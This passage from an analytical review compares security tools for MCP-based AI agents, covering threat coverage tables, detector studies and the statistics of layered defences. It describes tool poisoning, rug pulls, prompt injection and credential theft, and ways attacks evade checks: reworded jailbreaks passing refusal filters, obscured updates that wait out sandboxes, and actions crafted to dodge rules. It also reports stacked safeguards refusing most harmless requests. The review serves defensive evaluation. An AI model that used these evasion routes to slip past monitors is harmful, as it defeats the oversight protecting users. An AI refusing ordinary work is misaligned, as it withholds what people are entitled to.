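| Privilege escalation (MCP-04) | An attacker misuses a server that has greater permissions | None | Promptfoo |

Together, the five tools therefore cover 10 of the 38 threats, or 26%. Shen and colleagues write that they cover "at most 18", but their table has only 17 marks, so the total could not reach 18 even if no two tools covered the same threat. "At most 18" is technically true, but most readers would conclude that the tools cover nearly half of the threats.

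Five of the ten threats are marked as covered by more than one tool. The three scanners together cover eight threats and the two proxies cover five. Both groups cover command injection, path traversal and data aggregation leakage, so they share three of the ten threats, a Jaccard index of 30%. Adding both proxies to the three scanners would cover two more threats, and adding the scanners to the proxies would cover five more.

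Two products can both be scanners and still have little overlap. Enkrypt AI's scanner and MCP-Scan together cover 7 threats but share only one, tool description poisoning (14%). Enkrypt AI's scanner overlaps more with Akto's proxy, sharing 2 of the 6 threats that either covers (33%).

The 30% figure also depends on counting MCP-Scan only as a scanner, although it used to include a proxy. If it counts in both groups, the groups share 6 of 10 threats, or 60%. Its mark for data aggregation leakage probably came from the old proxy, because checking tool descriptions doesn't reveal what the tools return. If MCP-Scan counts only as a scanner and loses that mark, the groups share 2 of 10, or 20%.

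Some of the gaps in the table are doubtful too. Shen and colleagues say that Enkrypt AI's scanner finds data exfiltration, that AI-Infra-Guard detects attacks combining several tools, and that Promptfoo offers monitoring, but none of the three has a mark for the corresponding threat. Adding those marks would raise the union from 10 threats to 12.

Counting shared threats can also miss overlap between tools that address different parts of the same attack. The note-taking attack involves a rug pull, a poisoned description and data exfiltration, and four of the five products have a mark for at least one of these. Enkrypt AI's scanner and Promptfoo's proxy share no threats, so their Jaccard index is zero. But the scanner might flag the sentence that the operator added, and the proxy might block the note containing the key, so either could prevent the theft if the other failed.

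### Thirteen defences and 49 attacks

MCP-DPT (Rostamzadeh et al.) compares more tools against a longer list, with 13 defences and 49 attacks. The marks in its table are very uneven.

| Attack | Defences with a mark, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 11 |
| Prompt injection | 8 |
| Instructions hidden in files | 6 |
| Leaking the agent's hidden instructions | 6 |
| Memory poisoning | 1 |
| Intercepting messages between client and server | 1 |
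| Redirecting a trusted server's name to an attacker's server | 1 |
| Changing the order of an agent's tool calls | 0 |
| Overloading the agent with expensive calls | 0 |
| Corrupting messages between agents | 0 |

If a company picked two of the 13 defences at random, there would be a 71% chance that both had a mark for tool poisoning and a 36% chance that both had one for prompt injection. There would be only a 15% chance that at least one had a mark for intercepted messages. On paper, a second tool is likely to repeat the first one's protection against tool poisoning and unlikely to add protection against intercepted messages.

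The marks for individual products are less reliable than this general pattern. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also published a summary of each defence's percentage coverage of their six layers, and it conflicts with the detailed table. They assign tool poisoning to the registry layer, and 11 of the 13 defences have a mark for tool poisoning. At most two defences can therefore have zero coverage of that layer, but four have zero in the summary.

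The problem seems to be worst for ToolHive, a product for deploying and managing MCP servers, and MCIP-Guardian, which checks whether a tool call fits its context. The summary gives ToolHive 100% on the registry layer and MCIP-Guardian 0%, and neither figure seems to fit the detailed marks. The summary also conflicts with the text. Rostamzadeh and colleagues write that every tool except MCP-Gateway has 0% coverage of the network layer, but the summary gives MCP-Guard and AIM-Guard-MCP 25% each. Using either table to choose between products would be unwise until someone corrects them.

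### Twelve defences and ten abilities

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 defences with a list of abilities that a secure agent platform should have. Most of the defences are research systems, such as CaMeL.

| Ability | Defences with at least a partial mark, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Checking tool calls before they run | 11 |
| Keeping outside content separate from instructions | 6 |
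| Supporting flexible rules | 6 |
| Recording actions for later review | 4 |
| Working with existing systems | 4 |
| Containing a program while it runs | 2 |
| Being easy to deploy | 2 |
| Recovering after an attack | 2 |
| Verifying where components came from | 1 |
| Protecting stored memory | 0 |

Researchers often choose the same point of control, but the 11 defences that use it do not necessarily stop the same attacks. MCP-Guard looks for malicious text in tool traffic, while CaMeL tracks where data came from. Both have a full mark for checking tool calls, but rewording an injection to evade MCP-Guard might not help it get past CaMeL.

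Partial marks also make the totals look better. If only full marks count, 8 defences check tool calls, 3 separate outside content from instructions, and 2 support flexible rules. Excluding partial marks cuts the total for flexible rules by two thirds.

Few defences help after an attack has succeeded, and benchmarks give developers little reason to build better ones. *Clawed and Dangerous* also examines ten benchmarks and finds that none measures how long an agent takes to recover or how quickly someone can revoke its permissions.

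### How the size of the categories changes the answer

The ten threats that the MCP-38 tools cover can look like a quarter of the problem or all of it, depending on the list used to classify them. Shen and colleagues match their threats to two OWASP lists, one for LLM applications and one for agents, and sort them into five groups of their own. The table below applies those groupings to the same five tools and 17 marks.

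| List | Categories | At least one threat covered | Every threat covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-38's individual threats | 38 | 10 (26%) | 10 (26%) |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | 10 | 5 (50%) | 1 (10%) |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | 10 | 6 (60%) | 0 |
| MCP-38's groups | 5 | 5 (100%) | 0 |

Coverage rises on the broader lists because a category counts as covered if the tools cover even one threat in it. Suppose the tools cover a random quarter of all threats, and each category has eight. The chance that they miss all eight threats in a category is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so about 90% of categories would appear covered. If a category counted only when the tools covered every threat in it, almost none would count.

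Broad categories can also make tools appear to overlap when they don't. Enkrypt AI's scanner has a mark for resource exhaustion, and Promptfoo's proxy has marks for data exfiltration and data aggregation leakage. MCP-38 puts all three threats in one group, "Data Exfiltration & Resource Abuse". Counted by group, the two products therefore share 1 of 4 (25%), although one looks for runaway costs and the other for leaked data.

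But merging categories doesn't always raise the Jaccard index. Akto and Promptfoo share 2 of 5 individual threats (40%). In OWASP's list for LLM applications, both shared threats fall under "Sensitive Information Disclosure", and the two products share 1 of 3 categories (33%).

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) counts both the attack categories and the individual attacks that each defence covers. It compares 12 defences with 23 attacks in seven categories, and no defence covers more than 34% of the attacks. "Zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every request instead of trusting any component, has a mark in all seven categories, while MCP-Guard has a mark in only two. Both cover 30% of the attacks, although the category count alone would suggest that zero trust covers more than three times as much as MCP-Guard.

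Acharya and Gupta also propose their own design, MCPShield, which they estimate would cover 91% of the attacks. That number is theoretical because they haven't built the system.

Broad lists make it easier for a product to claim nearly complete protection. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that checks digital signatures and company policies before each operation, and reports that it covers nine of OWASP's ten risks for LLM applications. The nine include data poisoning, which they mark as partly covered because the system doesn't protect the model's training data. They tested 11 attack patterns, which their table links to only five of the ten risks.

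Longer lists have the opposite effect. *Securing the Tool Layer* (Yergattikar, 2026) starts from a catalogue of more than 80 attack techniques. A tool that stopped ten of them would cover less than 12.5% of the catalogue, though those ten might fall into most of OWASP's categories.

How finely a list should divide attacks depends on its purpose. Chu objects that one label can cover attacks needing different defences, which is a reason to split broad categories. But a list can also split one problem into several entries that a single defence would handle. Rostamzadeh and colleagues list overloading a server and overloading an agent separately, while MCP-38 combines them under resource exhaustion.

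### What a mark can mean

Even on a single list, two marks can stand for very different amounts of protection. MCPSecBench, a benchmark, has the highest coverage of the 12 defences that Acharya and Gupta compare. They include it because it evaluates defences such as safety instructions in the model's prompt, but it doesn't block attacks itself. In its tests, existing protections succeeded less than 30% of the time on average. The zero-trust entry is a set of principles that someone would have to turn into working software.

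A mark for a category can also give a tool credit for attacks it doesn't address. MCPS, a system that signs MCP messages, has marks in two of Acharya and Gupta's categories, which contain six attacks in all. Its score of 26% is 6 of 23, so it seems to get credit for all six. Elsewhere, Acharya and Gupta write that no defence addresses two of them, session hijacking and confusion between protocols. Without those two, the score would be about 17%.

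In other cases, a tool limits the damage from an attack without stopping it. Rajagopalan and Rao count prompt injection as covered because their system blocks operations that break the company's policy. The injected text can still mislead the model into using any operation the policy allows. The protection also depends on the customer, who has to write the policy.

The marks for data aggregation leakage in MCP-38 look generous for a different reason. Shen and colleagues define this threat as combining facts that are harmless on their own, such as a name from one tool and a schedule from another. Akto's proxy removes personal data from traffic, which helps if a message contains a home address, but a filter that checks each message separately might find nothing to remove when each fact is harmless.

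A missing mark doesn't always mean a tool does worse, either. Shen and colleagues give MCP-Scan a mark for tool description poisoning but don't give AI-Infra-Guard one, although the two scanners did equally well on it in Zhao and colleagues' test.

Researchers also rate the same product differently. *Clawed and Dangerous* gives only one defence, MCP-Guard, a mark for verifying where components came from. Acharya and Gupta give MCP-Guard no mark for server trust, the category that includes compromised components. They credit it with covering prompt injection, while *Clawed and Dangerous* gives it no mark for keeping outside content separate from instructions. Those last two judgments can both be right, because MCP-Guard tries to recognise malicious text but leaves the text it accepts mixed with everything else the model reads.

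### What the tables agree on

Together, the tables in MCP-38, MCP-DPT and *Clawed and Dangerous* have 30 tool entries, covering 28 different products and systems. Only MCP-Scan and MCP-Guard appear twice, so repeated tools don't explain why the tables agree when they do.

In all three papers, protection is concentrated around the agent's tools. MCP-38 lists three of five products as addressing command injection, MCP-DPT lists 11 of 13 defences as addressing tool poisoning, and *Clawed and Dangerous* lists 11 of 12 as checking tool calls. Developers put their defences in similar places, but that doesn't mean any two are redundant, since one may read tool descriptions and another may check the arguments of a call.

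The tables also consistently show little protection for stored memory. None of the 12 defences in *Clawed and Dangerous* protects it, and only one of the 13 in MCP-DPT has a mark for memory poisoning. Shen and colleagues treat memory poisoning as an example of a broader threat, an agent's gradual drift from its goals, which none of their five products covers. Acharya and Gupta's proposed design also leaves out memory poisoning, because they think a protocol-level defence can't solve it.

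This is the most convincing gap because it appears on lists of different lengths and among different tools. But it may have narrowed since the spring, given the defences tested in the CarryoverBench study.

Two of the tables suggest that communication is poorly protected. None of the five products in MCP-38 covers intercepted messages, stolen sessions or the redirection of a server's name, and MCP-DPT has only one mark each for interception and redirection. Neither table has a mark for attacks in which one agent corrupts the messages or shared information that another relies on. *Clawed and Dangerous* has no separate column for network security or messages between agents, so it can't be used to check these findings.

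The network gap is probably less serious than it looks. Ordinary encryption already prevents many attempts to intercept messages, and Shen and colleagues recommend encrypted connections and unpredictable session IDs against session theft. MCP server developers and operators can implement both without buying an agent-security product. Messages between agents are harder to protect this way, because encryption doesn't help when the sending agent is itself under attack.

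The gap at the host may also be partly due to which tools the researchers chose. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the host needs more protection, but the 13 defences they chose are add-on products and research systems. They don't include the controls built into coding agents, such as path restrictions and network isolation. A developer who has turned on those controls may have host-level protection that these tables don't show.

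## Do different kinds of tool catch what the others miss?

A scanner can miss a change made after installation, but a runtime tool may still detect its effects. This is the main argument for running both.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign each attack a secondary layer for the same reason. A rug pull can pass the registry's checks, so the host has to contain it when the tool runs. They add that a team with a single defence usually has no guidance on what happens if it fails.

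In the note-taking example, the theft succeeds only if a scanner, a hook and a firewall all fail. A rescan after the operator's edit might flag the new description. If it doesn't, the hook might block the agent from opening the key. If the hook covers only the shell tool, the firewall might still detect the key inside the note.

But this shows only that each tool has a chance to catch the attack. A second tool adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the first, or if it can't tell attacks from ordinary work.

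### A scanner and runtime tools on the same sessions

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* compares the two kinds directly. The researchers ran a coding agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, through 4,047 sessions, each in its own container. For every session they saved the tool list, the agent's transcript and a record of the system calls, so different tools could judge the same events.

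Cisco's scanner, running offline with its pattern rules, had a tool list to check in 1,907 sessions. Another 2,068 sessions had no server for it to inspect. In those sessions, attacks came through a file, a web page, a retrieved document, the agent's stored memory or the user's own prompt.

The scanner did no better than chance. In the 1,871 scanned sessions that the researchers scored, it flagged 16% of those in which an attack took effect (116 of 731) and 16% of the rest (about 186 of 1,140). Of the 82 malicious changes to servers, 52 left the tool list unchanged, so better rules for reading tool lists would not have caught them.

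The false-positive rate somewhat overstates the scanner's mistakes, though, because the 1,140 sessions include some with a tampered server whose attack never took effect. If the scanner flagged a poisoned description that the agent ignored, the study counted a false alarm, but a security team would want that warning.

The researchers also tested Falco, an open-source program that checks system calls against rules for suspicious behaviour. It flagged every session, harmful or not. Its default rules are meant for servers, where programs rarely open a shell, read the system's list of user accounts or create hidden files. Claude Code does all three during ordinary work.

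The scanner flagged too little and Falco flagged too much, and combining them would work no better than using one alone. A team that acted on a flag from either tool would stop everything, as it would with Falco alone. Waiting for both to flag something would give the scanner's result, because Falco also flags everything the scanner flags. Two tools can complement each other only if each can distinguish at least some attacks from harmless activity.

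The study's own detectors could. The table shows their results on the same 1,871 sessions and their overlap with the scanner on the 731 attacks.

| Detector | Evidence it used | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks only the scanner caught | Attacks neither caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | System calls | 98.1% | 2.6% | 1 | 13 |
| XGBoost | System calls, tool list, prompt and transcript | 92.2% | 3.8% | 8 | 49 |
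| TabPFN | The same | 91.7% | 4.0% | 10 | 51 |
| Qwen3-80B, given 14 examples | The same | 73.2% | 7.3% | 41 | 155 |

The detectors caught between 75% and 98% of the attacks that the scanner missed, which the researchers call complementary coverage. But the scanner adds little to the detectors. Adding it to the Llama detector would catch one more attack and could add up to 186 false alarms. The scanner caught 41 of the 196 attacks that Qwen missed, but that rate of 21% is not much higher than the 16% of other sessions it flagged.

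These detectors would probably do worse in practice. Three of them had trained on the same kinds of attack from the same agent, and Qwen's examples covered every family of attack in the test. The Llama detector also seems to have relied partly on details such as network addresses and file names. The researchers measured *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful session higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On families of attack missing from its training, the Llama detector scored 0.92. It scored 0.76 when the researchers hid most addresses and temporary file names and retrained it.

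The detectors also check a session after it has ended. In the note-taking example, one might alert the developer that the key had leaked, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from sending it.

The study has better evidence that different kinds of *information* reveal different attacks. The researchers trained or prompted ten detectors on application evidence (the tool list, prompt and transcript), on system calls, and on both. These are the average AUROC scores for three of the 12 types of attack:

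| Attack | Application evidence | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A retrieved document contains hidden instructions | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Planted text steers the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The copied credentials never appear in the transcript, and the hidden instructions change the agent's text without producing unusual system calls. A team that monitored only the transcript or only system calls would do badly at detecting one of these attacks.

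More information doesn't help every detector. On unfamiliar attack families, seven of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of evidence, but the Llama detector fell from 0.92 with system calls alone to 0.79 with both. Some attacks, such as a tool that returns false information, leave no trace in either layer.

### Reading an update, or running it

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo et al., 2026) studies rug pulls in which a tool's code changes but its description stays the same. It reports that seven agent frameworks let a tool keep its permissions after such a change. The malicious updates it tested nearly always worked, and the tools kept doing their normal jobs. A firewall that reads only the agent's prompts and tool results could not have detected these attacks, because the harm happened inside the tool.

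They tried three ways to check an update before accepting it.

- Comparing files. Because a fingerprint raises an alarm for every change, Kan and colleagues tried accepting any update that was similar enough to the approved version. No threshold let every legitimate update through and stopped every malicious one.
- Reading the code. A language model rejected nearly all the malicious updates when the code was readable. Most got through once a commercial tool had obscured the code, which honest developers also do to protect their work.
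- Running the code in a sandbox and monitoring what it does. This caught every malicious update in the main test, readable or obscured, with no false alarms on the harmless versions.

A sandbox reveals only what the tool does during the test. Kan and colleagues built an update that passed because it behaved well in the sandbox and attacked later. In a separate comparison, a sandbox test took about six times as long as reading the code.

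Reading code and running it therefore have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to do both. A reviewer might spot a suspicious condition that the sandbox never triggers, and the sandbox might reveal what unreadable code does. Kan and colleagues didn't measure the combination, and an attacker could try to defeat both with obscured code that waits before acting. A marketplace could refuse all obscured code. NVIDIA's SkillSpector did so in their tests, but it also rejected every legitimate update whose code was obscured.

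Neither check would protect the developer in the note-taking example, because the notes server runs on someone else's machine. Kan and colleagues recommend tying approval to the exact code someone examined and limiting what a tool can do when it runs. For a remote server, the developer can control only the second.

### Crediting each defence with what it adds

An overall score for a set of defences doesn't show which ones stopped the attacks. To separate their effects, *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tests attacks on four versions of the same simple application. One had no defences, one had only a filter that refuses requests containing known attack phrases, and one had only usage limits. The fourth had both the filter and the limits, plus a login for the list of tools and a filter for credentials and personal data.

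The test used 17 attacks, each of which could produce several findings. A finding is one response that shows a weakness.

| Threat | No defences | Refusal filter | Usage limits | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the application's hidden instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
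| Unlimited use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The filter is credited with stopping jailbreaks and leaked instructions. Only the full set closed the open tool list, so the login is credited with that fix. Crediting each defense separately is more useful than giving a total, because a team that already has the filter can see that a second filter of the same kind would leave 25 findings unfixed.

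The usage limits look like the best single defence mostly because they included a cap of five requests a second and the test happened to send its attacks in quick bursts. The cap cut off many attacks before they could succeed, regardless of their content. When Maiorano sent a different set of 60 attack prompts more slowly, the usage limits blocked none of them. A company that raised the cap for a busy customer could therefore bring back a data leak without knowing that the cap had been hiding it.

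Maiorano then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five new versions of each of the 60 prompts. The refusal filter had blocked 20% of the original jailbreaks but blocked only 5% of the reworded ones. Its block rate for attempts to extract the hidden instructions fell from 25% to zero. The samples are small, and the 25% is only two prompts out of eight.

The full set of defences, which had no findings in the first test, blocked only 10% of the 60 original prompts and 2% of the reworded ones, the same as the filter alone. This is partly because the login protects a different part of the application and the data filter edits replies without blocking them. But the zero in the table shows only that these defences stopped 17 particular attacks.

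All four versions were small programs that imitate an LLM application, so a real product might give different results. Maiorano's method also can't show whether defences help or hinder one another, because that would require testing every combination.

### The arithmetic of layers

People often justify using several layers by multiplying their miss rates. Suppose, for illustration, that three layers miss 40%, 50% and 60% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of attacks get past all three. If the two weaker layers miss everything that the best one misses, 40% get past all three, and the weaker layers add nothing.

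False alarms add up too. If three layers each wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they stop 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. If all three stop the same harmless actions, the figure is only 5%. Layers that make the same mistakes therefore catch fewer attacks together, but also stop fewer harmless actions.

Requiring two of the three layers to agree would cut false alarms to 0.7%, but it would catch only 50% of attacks, fewer than the best layer catches alone. *WAInjectBench* (2025), which combines detectors for web-browsing agents, describes the same tradeoff between acting on any one detector's flag and taking a majority vote.

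Real layers usually fall somewhere between independent and identical. For two layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With miss rates of 40% and 50%, independent layers (ρ = 0) would both miss 20% of attacks. A correlation of 0.4 raises this to about 30%. It can't go above 40%, because two layers can't both miss more attacks than the better one misses.

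The formula is exact when both layers judge the same input, but it requires a measured ρ, and few people have measured it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone in security recommends layers but nobody says how much each one contributes. Low overlap between two tools' flags doesn't show that each catches attacks the other misses, because the flags may be false alarms, as many of the skill scanners' flags were.

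### Do agent defences fail together?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether different checks on an agent's actions catch what the others miss. Five checks judged 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 pattern rules, and the other four were language models (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models).

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both actually missed |
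|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the separate miss rates gave a good estimate of how many dangerous actions the rules and a model would both miss. But when two models were paired, both missed almost five times as many dangerous actions as this method predicted.

Yang turns this into a number of equivalent independent layers. If one layer misses 10.5% of dangerous actions, *n* independent layers like it would miss 0.105ⁿ. The two models missed 5.2%, which gives an *n* of about 1.3. Across all the pairs, two models were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules plus one model were worth 1.9 to 2.1. (These ranges count a request for human review as a miss.)

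Using a second model from another company didn't help much. Yang added a DeepSeek model, and it shared failures with the others about as strongly as the Claude models did with one another. Some cases are hard for every model, and this difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the extra shared failures, depending on how Yang measured it.

A check's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but it caught nothing new when added to three models, because they had already caught nearly all of the same actions and the rest made no difference to the final result. Yang also compared adding the rules with adding a fourth model to each of the four possible sets of three. In total, the rules caught 86 actions that the three models had missed, and the fourth model caught 22.

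That gap depends on whether a check's request for human review counts as a catch. If it does, the totals become 31 and 21. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than the other checks, so it looks excellent if someone at the company reads those requests, but ordinary otherwise.

Yang's results are good evidence for combining fixed rules with a language model, but the statistical tests were too weak to prove that the two fail independently. The tested actions also came from the project that developed the rules, and the developers had tuned the rules on some of them. On a separate set of cloud-related actions, the rules missed 53%, which would limit the benefit of combining the two even if they did fail independently.

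Every check missed most of the risky shell scripts from another team. The overlap between what the rules missed and what the models missed was about midway between the level expected from independent failures and complete overlap. None of the tests included an attacker who adapts. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so only the model could still catch it.

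The agent's own model is also a layer of defense, because an injection that gets past a filter works only if the model follows it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that attacks missed by two widely used detectors succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and attacks they caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The missed attacks were therefore about as effective as the caught ones, which suggests that the detectors and the models they protected failed roughly independently, so multiplying their failure rates is reasonable here. If a detector misses 20% of attacks and the model follows 40% of those, about 8% of all attacks succeed.

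Layers can also change one another's behaviour, and this can't be calculated from separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on chatbots rather than agents, with an attacker who adapted to the defences. They recorded which harmful requests got past each of six safeguards separately, and from this predicted that 47% would get past all six. When they attacked the combined system, 57% did. The best single safeguard had let through 65%, so adding the other five helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

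A seventh safeguard, a model trained to recognise harmful requests, let through only 3% by itself. Adding the other six brought this down to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect on harmless requests was much larger. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them, all chosen to resemble harmful ones. Together they refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the chatbot reads, and in combination they caused refusals that neither caused separately. The chatbot was a small model from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current agents, but a team could run the same comparison on its own defences using ordinary work.
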